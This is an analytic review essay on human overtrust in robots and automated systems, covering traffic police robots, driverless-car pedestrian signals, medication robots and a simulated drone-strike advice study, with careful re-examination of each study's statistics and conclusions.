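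Jois and Wagner (2021), in *What Happens When Robots Punish?*, had 40 people sort coloured chips into containers while wearing a plywood exoskeleton whose arm joints could lock. Anyone who sorted 40 chips in two minutes earned an extra three dollars. Whenever they put a chip in the wrong container or worked too slowly, a recorded voice told them they were being punished and had to stop for ten seconds. In one of the two rounds, the exoskeleton also locked their arms.

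For half of the participants, the robot decided on its own when to punish. For the others, an experimenter pressed the button, but only when the software had detected a mistake, and the recording was in the experimenter's voice. Participants could cheat by continuing during the ten-second punishment. They obeyed every punishment in 30 of 40 rounds with the human and in 21 of 40 with the robot. Jois and Wagner suggest that people may not grant a robot the social authority to punish.

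The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.036), but there are reasons for caution. Jois and Wagner had not planned to analyse compliance, and their test treats the two rounds from each person as if they came from different people. The way they measured compliance is a bigger problem. People made about two more mistakes per round with the robot, so they had about two more punishments to obey, and a single lapse made the whole round count as disobedient. If people obeyed each punishment nine times out of ten, whoever gave it, two extra punishments would cut a 75% rate of full compliance to about 61%, which would account for more than half of the gap between the human and the robot.

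Ignoring the punishment was also sometimes fair, because the sensors misread about one chip in 40. Someone who reached the target could expect roughly one punishment for a mistake they had not made. The study is weak evidence that people resist punishment from robots. It is consistent with the experiments on supervision, in which people usually obeyed a robot less than a human.

The traffic robots in China do not need people to accept a robot's right to punish, because only the police have that right. But a rider who knows that the police receive a file after a third ignored reminder has a reason to comply even without trusting or respecting the robot. Riders' compliance is therefore hard to interpret, because a plain camera with a loudspeaker and the same connection to the warning centre might work equally well.

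### How the public sees them

Most of the park visitors who talked to NBC News in Huntington Park liked the robot, but all of them admitted that they did not know everything it could do. A snack bar worker said that people felt secure with it there and could leave their children, and that he felt more comfortable walking to his car at night. One mother asked who was guiding it and "Should I still call 911?" These interviews are not a survey, but they show people relying on a robot without fully knowing what it could do. That is worrying if parents really were leaving their children in its care.

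Ross Knepper, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told NBC News that people fill gaps in their knowledge with what they have seen in films. Designers can encourage this by making a robot look human. McClurg cites work by Agrawal and Williams, who found that people complied more often with a robot security guard when they saw it as more human-like. A robot's body made no clear difference in the experiments on supervised work, so appearance may matter more when people have only a moment to decide who is speaking.

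A robot without a uniform or an institution behind it can have very little authority. In *Too good to be true* (2024), a study of how people react to free gifts, researchers left a small humanoid robot in charge of some cookies. Twenty-one people stole cookies, and nine touched the robot uninvited, including eight who kept pressing its power button. The robot said "Do not touch me" or told them not to take cookies without permission. Two people quickly walked away, but most of the others found it funny and touched the robot more, until the experimenters stopped them. Nobody behaved like this when a human was in the robot's place. The robot in Sydney that told people an exit was closed was much more effective, but it was far larger and stood in front of the door.

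People's views of a police robot also depend on what they think of the police. Isaacs and colleagues point out that four-legged robots can remind Black Americans of the long history of police using dogs against them. New York's police drew public criticism for using their robot dog, Digidog, in a Bronx neighbourhood and a Manhattan housing project. Joh worries that a large force of tireless patrol robots could feel like an occupation. A robot with a friendly voice may seem helpful to tourists beside West Lake but threatening to people who already feel the police watch them too closely.

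### Polite reminders and police uniforms

A spoken reminder is one of the safest things a robot can say to a stranger. A rider knows whether they are wearing a helmet, so a false reminder only annoys them briefly, while a correct one might save them from a head injury. People can therefore safely listen even to a fairly inaccurate robot. SUPCON says it aims to remind people before a bad habit forms instead of punishing them afterwards, and this seems better for everyone. Isaacs and colleagues warn that machines could enforce minor laws far more completely than lawmakers intended, and suggest building in some leeway, which Hangzhou's three reminders roughly provide.

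None of these benefits obviously requires a police cap. The uniform may make people more likely to listen, but nobody has published a comparison of robots with and without it. A city could test this by dressing half its robots in plain reflective vests and changing nothing else. If riders put on their helmets just as often, the caps and badges would have only disadvantages. People would still expect a police robot to do what police officers do, as Guebara did, and criminals could dress their own robot in the same clothes. A cap and vest are easier to copy than the police badges that American investigators faked.

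Designers will also be tempted to make the robots sterner. Jois and Wagner describe an experiment by Mizumaru and colleagues, who studied how human security guards approach people and programmed a humanoid robot to do the same. The robot asked people to stop using their phones while walking. More of them complied when it approached the way guards do when telling someone off than when it approached in a friendly way. McClurg cites research in which people complied more with a robot that used coercive language than with one that offered rewards. A police force that judges its robots by how many people obey them will have a reason to make them sterner, even though people would be just as likely to obey a stern robot when its camera has made a mistake.

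The Chinese police robots currently only give reminders and directions, so people who know this can recognize a robot that demands a fine or an identity card as a fake. This protection against impostors may not last, because Shenzhen authorities plan to have robots assist with drunk-driving checks and the first steps at accident scenes, according to Shenzhen Daily. Drivers there will then need some way to confirm that a roadside robot belongs to the police, such as an officer standing next to it.

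## Driverless cars that signal pedestrians to cross

People crossing a road without traffic lights watch whether the approaching car slows down, and they may also look for a nod or a wave from the driver. Because a driverless car has no driver to do this, engineers have proposed putting lights, signs and projectors on the outside. Researchers call these devices external human-machine interfaces, or eHMIs. Google filed the first known patent for one in 2013. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviews 620 publications on the subject, with designs ranging from light bars to robotic eyes.

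Some displays on driverless cars show the car's status, for example with the word "Braking" or a light that means the car is giving way. Others instruct the pedestrian, for example with the word "Walk". A pedestrian may take either as permission to cross, but "Braking" only means that this car is slowing down, and the whole road must be safe for "Walk" to be right.

At an ordinary crossing, a green walking figure is reliable because drivers face a red light at the same time. A car that displays the same figure has no control over other drivers. The symbol suggests an authority the car doesn't have, much like the police caps on China's traffic robots.

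### One wrong signal in twelve

Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019), in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, reported what they believed was the first experiment on overtrust in driverless cars' signals to pedestrians. Eighteen people in virtual-reality headsets walked along a pavement until a waste container forced them to step into the road. A banknote in the middle of the road gave them another reason to step out. A driverless car then appeared 39 metres away, travelling at 30 km/h, with a green walking figure or a yellow hand on its front. The researchers had explained both symbols beforehand.

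Each person did this 12 times. For nine of the people, the display was wrong in the ninth run. The car either drove on while showing the green figure or stopped while showing the hand.

All nine people who saw a wrong display waited, even those whose car had come to a complete stop. In the other 207 runs, everyone did what the display indicated. Participants may have been crossing only when the display and the car's movement agreed, which is a sensible rule when waiting takes a few seconds. Those who waited in front of a stopped car said they did so because of the yellow hand, so they relied too much on the display, though harmlessly.

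The experiment provides little evidence about the dangerous error, because only four or five people saw a green figure on a car that didn't stop. Even if a third of all pedestrians would step out in that situation, there would be a 13% to 20% chance that nobody in a group that small would do so.

People's trust in the display and confidence in the car fell sharply in the ninth run and recovered in the tenth. Seven of the nine hesitated during the error, but there was hardly any hesitation in the next three runs. Holländer and colleagues think this quick recovery could lead to overtrust. They also report that the error significantly affected confidence in the car, but this comparison covers all 12 runs, and the group that saw the error had the higher average (4.01 out of 5, compared with 3.56). The drop in the ninth run is better evidence that the error affected confidence.

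### Stepping out in front of a moving car

People were much less cautious in a larger experiment at the University of Leeds, which Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) describe in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*. Sixty volunteers could walk freely around a room nine metres long, where projectors surrounded them with a virtual street. A driverless car came round a blind corner at 30 mph. The consent form explained that a pulsing white band of light meant the car was giving way. If the light stayed off, the car might stop or drive on.

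The light came on in 18 of the first 36 encounters and was right every time. In the next encounter, it came on when the car was 38 metres away, less than three seconds from the volunteer, and the car kept going at full speed. The same failure happened again after 12 more normal encounters.

For half the volunteers, the light normally came on one second before the car began to brake, and for the others it came on one second after. The table shows how many people were in the road when the car passed.

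| Normal timing of the light | First failure | Second failure |
|---|---|---|
| One second before braking | 10 of 28 (36%) | 0 of 28 |
| One second after braking began | 9 of 25 (36%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |

In the first failure, 19 of 53 people were in the road, and the car hit some of them. In the 636 earlier encounters in which the light stayed off and the car drove on, people were in the road only four times, so general carelessness in the simulator doesn't explain why 19 were there during the failure. The researchers left out seven volunteers who had repeatedly walked in front of cars that weren't stopping, but including them made little difference to the results.

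The white light signaled the car's own movement and didn't tell people to cross, but more than a third of them still followed it into the path of a moving car. Avoiding instructions therefore doesn't protect pedestrians when the signal is wrong. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that a correct signal can also mislead people, because the car may be giving way to somebody else further down the road.

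People became more cautious after the first failure. Their trust in the car fell to about 2 out of 10 during the failure and rose again straight away, but both groups then stepped out later than before. Only five people were in the road in the second failure, all from the group used to the later light. The researchers had expected the group with the earlier light to do worse. They suggest that an earlier light gives people more time to check whether the car is slowing. They came up with this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment. The second failure came soon after the first, and people might not stay as careful after a thousand correct signals.

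It is unclear whether the 19 people in the road were overtrusting the car. After 18 correct signals, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 20 chance that the next one is wrong. On a real street, that would be far too high a risk to take just to save a second or two. But nobody gets hurt in a simulator, and the researchers had told the volunteers that the light meant the car was giving way, so some of them may have trusted the researchers more than the car.

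### The car in the next lane

The software in a driverless car controls the car's brakes, so a message about braking can be very reliable, but it doesn't control a van overtaking in the next lane. If, for example, a car showing a "give way" signal stops 99.9% of the time, but another vehicle is coming through in the next lane 5% of the time, the message "Stopping" would be true 99.9% of the time, while "Walk" would be right only about 95% of the time. Cameras could help the car detect the van, but the van's driver could still speed up after the sign came on.

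*Road Vehicles — Ergonomic aspects of external visual communication* (2018), a report from the International Organization for Standardization, describes several accidents that human drivers caused by waving schoolchildren across the road without realising that other cars were speeding through the adjacent lane. Campaigns in Israel and Sweden have told drivers not to wave pedestrians across.

In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this danger by having 45 people aged 20 to 28 cross two lanes of driverless cars in virtual reality. In some trials, only the cars in one lane gave way. A "Walk" sign on one of those cars was then wrong about the road as a whole, while a "Braking" sign was still true.

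The researchers counted people as misled if they spent unusually little time both looking at and waiting for the cars that weren't giving way. When only the cars in the far lane gave way and only they had displays, "Walk" misled 24 of the 45 people (53%) and "Braking" misled five (11%). When the near lane gave way instead, "Walk" misled 19 (42%) and "Braking" seven (16%).

Other results from the experiment complicate this seemingly strong evidence against instructions. When the cars in both lanes had displays and traffic in the near lane gave way, "Braking" misled about 30% of people and "Walk" only 4%. The measure of being misled also partly reflects how fast people decide, since people who decide quickly look and wait less.

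Ye and colleagues also measured how soon a car arrived after the pedestrian had cleared the near lane. The gap averaged 2.6 seconds when no car had a display, and between 1.2 and 2.0 seconds with every combination of displays. When only one lane had displays, people had no more time with "Braking" than with "Walk". Both kinds of display seem to have made people cross with less time to spare, which is a more serious finding than the difference between the two displays.

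### Official advice and cars on the road

ISO's 2018 report says that giving pedestrians guidance is "not recommended at this point in time". Besides the danger from other vehicles, it notes that people vary in how well they understand signs meant to tell them it is safe to walk. It adds that existing vehicle signals, such as brake lights and indicators, show what the vehicle is doing or about to do, not what other people should do. The report is more open to displays of intent, such as "intend to yield". *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025) likewise says that researchers have recommended conveying the vehicle's intent instead of commands, but that specific guidelines remain unresolved.

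The 2018 report is still current. In March 2025, ISO added *Road vehicles — Ergonomic design guidance for external visual communication*, which is meant to support a future standard. It covers message content and how displays should work with the car's movement. Toyota, whose researchers contributed to it, says it highlights that the car's movement can itself communicate with pedestrians, which could make some extra hardware unnecessary.

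Both documents are non-binding guidance. According to Tran and colleagues, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration have begun discussing external signals, but binding rules are rare. Official discussions have focused on making the signals visible, keeping them from conflicting with existing traffic signals, and reducing the risk that people misread them.

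Waymo has tried out a display in the roof dome of its driverless taxis in the United States, while most of the publicly documented driverless services in China appear to have no special displays. Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise lights that show when a car is driving itself. These lights don't invite anyone to cross, but they could still encourage pedestrians to step out if people expect automated cars to brake for them. ISO's 2018 report mentions the concern that people will take advantage of such cars.

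It isn't clear that the cars need displays. Tran and colleagues note that pedestrians rely mainly on how a vehicle moves, and that this largely held in early trials where hidden drivers made the cars appear driverless. Displays tend to look clearly useful in virtual reality, but results with physical prototypes are more mixed. The evidence of harm may also not carry over to real streets, since all three experiments on misleading displays used simulated traffic.

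### People who need a clear message

An advantage of instructions is that people find them easy to act on. Ye's participants rated "Walk" as more useful and more satisfying than "Braking". When only the near lane had displays, they waited an average of 7.6 seconds with "Walk" and 8.9 with "Braking". A young child may not work out what "Braking" means for someone who wants to cross, and ISO's 2018 report notes that children have particular difficulty judging the speed of traffic. People with poor sight may not see whether the car is slowing down.

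A car has no more control over the next lane when the pedestrian is a child, even though it could easily be a better judge of traffic than the child. The drivers in ISO's example were waving to schoolchildren. Pedestrians who judge traffic poorly would gain most from an instruction, but they are also the least able to notice when it is wrong. They can often wait, or cross with someone else's help, instead of choosing between the car's judgement and their own.

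A message can also be clear without being an instruction. "Braking" is a rather poor status message, because a car can brake without stopping. "This car has stopped" is easier to understand and doesn't imply anything about other traffic. Researchers should compare a message like this with "Walk" before concluding that children need instructions.

Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants in *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (2026) wanted displays to show clearly when a car was slowing down and when it had fully stopped. The researchers revised their designs to show this and to avoid words and symbols that give instructions. Participants also wanted several kinds of visual signal on the same car, since a dyslexic person might prefer an abstract light and a colour-blind person might need text or a symbol.

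None of these visual signals helps a blind pedestrian, so the researchers chose speech for the audible part of their design. ISO's 2018 report recommended visual signals partly because other sounds could conflict with the warning noise that US rules require quiet electric cars to make. That concern is reasonable, but a short spoken message from a car that has already stopped might be a good compromise if tests show that people can still hear the warning noise of other cars.

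Even with a clear status message, pedestrians have to check the other lanes themselves, which some people can't do safely. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) suggests that driverless cars could coordinate when they give way and what they display. A joint signal from linked cars could cover more than one lane, but it wouldn't cover cyclists or cars with human drivers. For a child or a blind person on a busy road, a crossing with traffic lights is still safer because the lights apply to every lane.

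## Taking medicine when a robot says so

Patients can rarely tell by looking at a pill whether it is the right one or whether it is due, so they rely on a label, their memory, another person or, increasingly, a machine. Many older people find it hard to manage their medicines, and *Supporting Human Autonomy in a Robot-Assisted Medication Sorting Task* (Wilson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) links the resulting problems to hospital stays and a greater need for nursing homes. Some home dispensers already talk. *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services* (Masala and Giorgi, 2025) describes one that recognises its user's face and can connect the user to a carer.

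### A robot that disagrees with its user

In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) studied what people would do if a robot that manages a family's appointments, test results and medicines contradicted them. They showed 176 people online a video of a Furhat, a talking robot head with an animated face. The video is filmed from the point of view of a user who comes home from a mindfulness class and asks the robot to log the class. The robot does so, then says that it is 4 PM and time for the user's medicine. The user remembers the medicine time as 5 PM.

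Participants imagined that they were the user and said what they would do. Of the 176 participants, 113 (64%) would follow the robot and take the medicine at 4 PM, 53 would take it at 5 PM, one would not take it, and nine answered "other". The paper's figure of 68% for those who followed the robot leaves out the ten people who chose neither time.

The video had four versions. When the user questioned the time, the robot either just stated it or explained where it came from. The robot was also either businesslike or friendly, and the friendly one greeted the user and recalled earlier conversations. Neither difference had a statistically significant effect on what people chose or how much they trusted the robot, but the explanation greatly changed what they thought had gone wrong. The "anything else" row and the head counts in the two middle columns are calculated from the published figures.

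| Most likely reason for the conflict | Robot didn't explain (88 people) | Robot explained (88 people) | Chose the robot's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own mistake | 44 | 19 | 55 of 63 (87%) |
| Somebody else changed the information | 4 | 31 | 12 of 35 (34%) |
| Something to do with the robot | 18 | 17 | 16 of 35 (46%) |
| The clocks or the time zone changed | 11 | 5 | 10 of 16 (63%) |
| Anything else | 11 | 16 | 20 of 27 (74%) |

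### Was it overtrust?

Wang and colleagues conclude that people tended to overtrust the robot. The 68% figure shows that people preferred the robot's time, but it is weak evidence of overtrust because the study didn't treat either time as the correct one.

The participants had fairly good reasons to follow the robot's instruction. The robot had a written schedule, and people write down medicine times because they forget them. The robot also contradicted the memory of a character in a video, not the participants' own. And a mistake would probably have done little harm, since an hour makes little difference with many medicines. But if a drug is dangerous when taken too soon after the previous dose, the user should follow the robot only if it is very likely to be right.

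The reason for the conflict also matters. Suppose the schedule is right 98% of the time and the user's memory 90%, the same rates as for the robot and the person in the clear corridor of the imaginary building. When they disagree and one of them is right, the schedule is right about 84% of the time, as the robot was. But if a relative with no medical training has been editing the schedule, so that it is right only 80% of the time, the figure drops to about 31%, and the user should trust their memory instead.

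Participants' answers fit this reasoning quite well. Most who blamed the user's memory or another user error followed the robot, while most who suspected that someone else had changed the information did not. This looks more like calibrated trust than blind obedience. However, participants chose a time before giving a reason, so some may have picked a reason to suit their choice.

The finding that explanations made no difference to people's choices is also shaky. Of the 88 people whose robot explained itself, 52 followed it, compared with 61 of the 88 whose robot didn't. If the rates in the table had held for both videos, the change in people's reasons alone would have lowered the share who followed the robot by about 15 percentage points. The share actually fell by 10. Wang and colleagues found that the drop was not significant (p = 0.183), but they would have needed about 340 people in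 each group to have a good chance of detecting a drop that size. The explanation may well have made some people more cautious.

"Overtrust" fits best for the 28 people who followed the robot although they thought that somebody had changed its information or that the robot was the cause. Some of them still had a defensible reason to follow it, because the second group includes people who thought the settings had been updated, and an update can be correct.

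A sensible patient might have rejected both of the times given and looked at the label or phoned the pharmacy. The questionnaire didn't list this as an answer, so anyone who wanted to check had to choose "other". Real patients could easily check, but the study can't show how many would.

### Who is behind the instruction?

When a home robot says that a medicine is due, its authority is delegated and should come from whoever prescribed the medicine. Even the prescriber usually cannot order the patient to take it, because a competent adult can refuse treatment. The robot is passing on advice that the patient has agreed to follow.

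Several people besides the doctor can change what the robot says. A pharmacist may have entered the dose, a daughter may have set the reminders, a young child may have changed them on a tablet, and the manufacturer writes the software that handles the clocks. The patient hears the same voice whoever made the last change, and may take a pill at four o'clock believing the doctor chose that time when someone else did.

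The experiment itself introduced the possibility that somebody else had changed the information. The robot's fuller explanation mentioned an iPad and "the family sharing account" before it gave 4 PM as the time in the latest schedule. Unsurprisingly, 31 people who heard this thought somebody else had made a change, compared with four who didn't hear it. They suggested that a partner had edited the wrong entry while setting a reminder, or that a child had been playing with the settings. The experiment therefore tested this clue more than transparency in general. Other tests of explanations appear later, with the design measures.

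A shared account also limits what the robot can explain, because the record shows that somebody in the household changed the time of a dose but not who did it or why. The patient needs to know who changed it to judge whether to follow the new time. A wife who has just spoken to the doctor may have made the change, or a child may have pressed the wrong button.

Some changes to a medicine schedule may be malicious. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on how abusive partners could use robots to control or harm somebody at home, and point out that changing a medicine time would be a simple way to do this. Outsiders could also hack the robot. Rules against machines posing as licensed clinicians would do little to prevent either, because the robot doesn't claim to be a doctor.

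Factories and laboratories prevent unauthorised changes with strict access controls, but Wang and colleagues doubt that these would be practical in a home, and they know of little research on alternatives. One option is to let anyone in the family add a reminder but allow only the patient, the pharmacist or a named carer to change a medicine. This would inconvenience families in which several people share the caring, but that seems well worth it to know whose instruction the robot is repeating.

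### Patients who would rather have a pharmacist

Some evidence suggests that patients don't overtrust medical robots. In *The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI pharmacy intravenous admixture services*, Gong, Tang and Peng (2024) asked 200 patients receiving infusions at a large public hospital in western China whether they wanted pharmacists or robots to prepare the drugs. They told the patients that neither option cost anything, that they wouldn't meet whoever did the work, and that the two performed about equally well. Of these patients, 187 (93.5%) chose the pharmacists. On a seven-point scale, the patients rated their trust in pharmacists at 5.07 and in robots at 3.95.

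The patients may have been too wary of the robot. Medical professionals told Gong and colleagues that pharmacists working without a robot check each prescription once and leave about 5% of the mixed solution behind. With the robot, the pharmacist and the machine each check the prescription, and only about 1% is left.

In further experiments with imagined illnesses, people said they understood pharmacists' work better than robots' work, although they did about equally badly on three factual questions about each. When asked to describe the process step by step, they found that they understood the pharmacist's work less well than they had thought. Their rating of that understanding fell from 5.65 to 4.51 out of 7, while their rating for the robot stayed at about 3.3. An informed-consent form that explained the process raised their sense of understanding the robot from 3.72 to 5.19, and Gong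 and colleagues recommend such forms as a way to increase trust. But people who only feel that they understand a robot may be no better at noticing its mistakes.

The survey result is compatible with the video experiment because the two involved different choices. Gong's patients could choose a pharmacist as easily as a robot, so even a mild preference was enough to decide their answer. Their average trust score of 3.95, close to the middle of the scale, suggests that many were lukewarm about robots rather than determined to refuse them. A user at home has no pharmacist in the room and has to choose between the robot and their own memory, which the robot has just made them doubt. Checking elsewhere takes more effort than following the robot. The same person could easily prefer a pharmacist when surveyed and still take a pill when the robot says it is time.

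How much people say they trust a robot can also depend on what they have just done. *Pediatric Robotics and Ethics* (Borenstein, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports that after the staged fire at Georgia Tech, many participants reasoned that they must have trusted the robot because they had followed it. If people infer their trust from their behaviour, a questionnaire given beforehand may predict that behaviour poorly.

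This explanation for why preferences and behaviour diverge is plausible but untested here, because Wang's participants only said what they would do, without an actual pill in front of them.

### When the robot points to the wrong pill

In *Friendly but Faulty*, Giorgi, Tirotto and colleagues (2022) had a small Nao robot tell 17 participants, most of them over 60, which of two supplements to take. The study took place at the University of Plymouth, in a laboratory furnished as a living room, and the robot ran without a hidden operator. The researchers had explained beforehand that the blue pill was for the daytime and the red one for the night, and they had labelled both cups.

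For ten participants, the robot said it was time for the daytime supplement but pointed to the red pill. It asked whether that was clear, then apologised and corrected itself. Afterwards, these participants rated their trust at 3.12 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.67 among the seven whose robot made no mistake.

In their later review, Masala and Giorgi, who both worked on the experiment, write that the error "significantly reduced" trust. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it compared two groups and didn't measure each person's trust before and after the error. The original paper also gives averages without testing the difference between them. A standard test on those averages gives p of about 0.24, so the difference could easily be chance. It would be sensible to trust a robot less after it confuses day with night, but a much larger experiment would be needed to confirm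 that people do.

A warm manner did not seem to restore lost trust. Some of the robots offered a handshake, responded to the participant's mood and apologised with a hand on the chest. After an error, people trusted these robots about as much as the cold ones (3.12 and 3.11). This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that warmth doesn't make people overlook a wrong instruction, but the comparison involved only four people with a warm robot and six with a cold one.

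The experiment does not show whether anyone would have taken the wrong pill, because the researchers had told participants not to swallow anything under any circumstances and the robot corrected itself almost at once. One 83-year-old woman said the robot "seemed irrelevant to my intellectual process of decision-making", while a 77-year-old man thought "you've got to trust the robot". These two answers don't show how many patients would share either view.

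*I am robot, your health adviser for older adults* (2025), another experiment with older adults, found that trust stayed steady whether the robot recommended a product or only gave information about it. Masala and Giorgi attribute the contrast with the Plymouth study to the stakes, which they describe as high for giving out medication and low for advice about supplements, but the pills in Plymouth were supplements too. A more obvious difference is that the Plymouth robot made a mistake.

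More worryingly, Masala and Giorgi report that in the second experiment, people whose robot had only described supplements trusted it less when it moved on to medicines, but people whose robot had recommended supplements continued to trust it when it recommended medicines for more severe conditions. They suggest that making recommendations makes a robot seem more expert. If so, a robot can gain authority as an expert just by sounding more decisive, even if its information is no better.

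### Advice at the pharmacy and in the clinic

Some patients have a good reason to prefer a robot. In *Do you wanna dance?* (2024), Hägglund, Andtfolk and colleagues asked six Finnish women, aged 29 to 37, to play a customer buying emergency contraception from a Furhat robot. About two months earlier, the women had acted out the same purchase with a pharmacist. Finnish pharmacies can sell these pills without a prescription but have to advise the buyer. The robot asked how long ago the customer had had sex, asked about allergies, illnesses and other medicines, and then presented the suitable options.

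Some of the women liked that a robot wouldn't judge them. One felt more at ease because "I can answer anything". Embarrassed customers may give a robot more honest answers than they would give a pharmacist, which would make its advice safer. Another woman thought people might instead give a robot untrue answers just to get to the next question.

They wanted the robot to speak quietly, in a private corner, and to repeat what they had told it so they could be sure it had understood. Some also wanted the information on a screen and a button to call a pharmacist. They wanted to be able to choose between the robot and a person. Only the most enthusiastic of the six trusted the robot's information with few reservations, and the most sceptical would have checked everything with a pharmacist.

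One woman felt powerless when the robot moved on without considering her answer about allergies. That could be a dangerous mistake in a real pharmacy, and customers might not notice it. When the robot misunderstood them, some of the women blamed themselves and began to speak more clearly. Many of Wang's participants likewise assumed that the user was at fault. A patient who thinks "I must have said it wrong" has noticed that something is wrong but doesn't blame the robot. Six interviews can't show how common this is, but it would be worth measuring in a larger study.

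The pharmacy robot followed fixed rules, but Van 't Klooster, Capasso and colleagues (2026), in *A GPT-reinforced social robot for patient communication*, connected a Furhat robot to a language model to answer questions about osteoarthritis. To prevent invented answers, they restricted it to websites that a Dutch hospital's rheumatology department had approved. Twenty people tried the robot in a laboratory, and then 21 patients and seven health professionals talked to it at the hospital, guided by a list of topics.

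Patients and professionals both liked the robot, rating the experience 2.13 and 1.89 respectively on a scale from −3 to 3. Both groups also generally found its information accurate and relevant. The professionals were better placed to judge that, and their complaints were about delivery. One said the robot sometimes packed four or five pieces of advice into a single sentence, and another noticed mispronounced words.

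van 't Klooster and colleagues did not test what patients had learned, and they published no count of wrong answers. Approved websites make errors less likely, but a model can still misread a good page or leave out a warning. Patients who ask a robot about their disease because they don't know the answer can't be expected to catch this. Their high ratings could therefore reflect a helpful robot or merely a fluent one. The clinic version used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes. Patients would then have even less practice at spotting them.

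Neither this pilot nor the video experiment tested how patients respond to medical advice that is known to be wrong. Researchers could test this safely with dummy pills and a labelled box. The robot would sometimes contradict a correct label and sometimes correctly warn that the label was out of date. Researchers could record which pill each person picked up to see whether people can tell a good correction from a bad one. They could also let participants phone a pharmacist, to see how many check.

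### Children who cannot refuse

Adults can decide for themselves whether to obey a medical robot, but a parent or therapist decides for a child, who bears the consequences. Borenstein and colleagues worry that parents may let a robot therapy coach dictate a child's routine even when the child is visibly distressed, because they trust the robot more than themselves to decide when to stop. Clinicians could do the same. Borenstein and colleagues imagine a patient in a robotic exoskeleton, a powered frame that moves the limbs, set for twenty repetitions. When the patient begins to complain of discomfort, the physician has to decide whether to stop the session or defer to the machine.

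These cases are hypothetical, and stopping isn't always right. Rehabilitation can be uncomfortable, and a parent who ends every session at the first complaint may slow the child's recovery. But the number twenty was chosen before the session began, and the parent can see how the child is doing now. Unless the robot can detect distress, it has no information that would justify overruling the parent.

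Some evidence suggests that parents expect too much of these devices. Borenstein, Wagner and Howard (2018), in *Overtrust of Pediatric Health-Care Robots*, surveyed parents of children with movement disabilities. More than 62% said they would typically or completely trust their child to handle risky situations, such as climbing stairs, in an exoskeleton, although the device may not be designed for such situations. However, the question was about trust in the child, and the survey didn't ask how much parents would trust the same child in those situations without the device. Three quarters of the parents had a child who had already used an exoskeleton, so some of their confidence may have come from experience.

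An exoskeleton on the stairs doesn't give orders either, so the survey is only indirect evidence about robot coaches. A robot therapy coach would also have a voice, a schedule and the apparent backing of the hospital. Borenstein and colleagues suggest designing a robot to work only when a carer is nearby or has given it permission to continue. That would remind parents that the decision is theirs, as long as they don't start giving permission out of habit. A therapist could also tell them on the first day that they may stop a session whenever they think the child has had enough, whatever number the robot has reached.

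## Robot advice on whether to kill

Someone deciding whether to fire a missile may have nobody else to ask and can't undo the decision, whereas a patient who doubts a robot can usually phone a pharmacist before taking a pill. Armed forces already use software to speed up such military decisions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, a program without a body that helps American forces identify targets. In the war against Iran, it reportedly gave commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days.

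### A robot that disagreed at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested whether a robot could change people's minds about a simulated drone strike. Participants saw eight aerial photographs one at a time, each for about two thirds of a second. Four had a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

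Participants answered and rated their confidence. The robot agreed or disagreed, and they answered again. The robot commented on the second answer, and participants then either fired a missile or withdrew. Each person did this 12 times. The robot disagreed with half of their first answers, whether or not they were right, and nobody told participants how well they were doing.

To make people take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that enemies who escaped would kill civilians, so never firing would not keep everyone safe.

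The 135 people in Experiment 1, mostly female undergraduates, worked with a humanoid robot that ran without a hidden operator. It stood in the room with 66 of them, and the other 69 saw a life-sized projection. Before the task, it told them that it could be wrong and that the decisions were theirs. They still reversed 58.3% of their identifications when it disagreed, compared with 1.2% when it agreed. Its physical presence made no significant difference.

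In Experiment 2, each of 423 people did the task online with one of three virtual robots. One was the same humanoid, with a face and gestures. Another was a box-like machine that had cameras and spoke the same lines. The last looked like the box but gave its verdicts only in text. The final row of the table is calculated from the published figures.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
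| First identification right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identification reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decision about firing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final identification right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Robot right when it disagreed | 28% | 35% |

People reversed their identification in 67.9% of disagreements with the humanoid, 68.9% with the talking box and 65.1% with the silent box. The gap between the humanoid and the silent box in these cases could easily be chance (p is about 0.2). Holbrook and colleagues conclude that human likeness modestly increased trust, but their test also includes cases in which the robot agreed, when hardly anyone changed their answer.

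*Study* (2024), UC Merced's announcement of the results, gives people's final accuracy as about 50%. That is roughly right for decisions where the robot disagreed with them, but its agreement did not lower accuracy like that. Over all 12 decisions in Experiment 1, accuracy would have fallen only to about 63%.

### Should they have ignored it?

Comparing r and h shows that participants should have ignored this robot. Its identifications were right half the time (r = 0.5), while people alone were right 72% of the time in Experiment 1 and 65% in Experiment 2. Because there were only two possible answers, the robot could be right in a disagreement only if the person was wrong. This happened in about 28% of disagreements in Experiment 1, far below the one-half threshold that applies when both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

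People did show some judgement. They were more likely to change their first answer when it was wrong, and those who changed it had been less confident in it (49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs). They were also less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than the reverse, which makes sense if they thought killing civilians by mistake was worse than letting enemies go.

But participants couldn't know that r was 0.5. The robot had said it was programmed to analyse such images, and a machine could plausibly identify a symbol that a person had seen for less than a second. Someone who believed the robot was right 90% of the time, and knew their own accuracy was 72%, would have expected it to be right in 78% of disagreements, so deferring to it would have been sensible.

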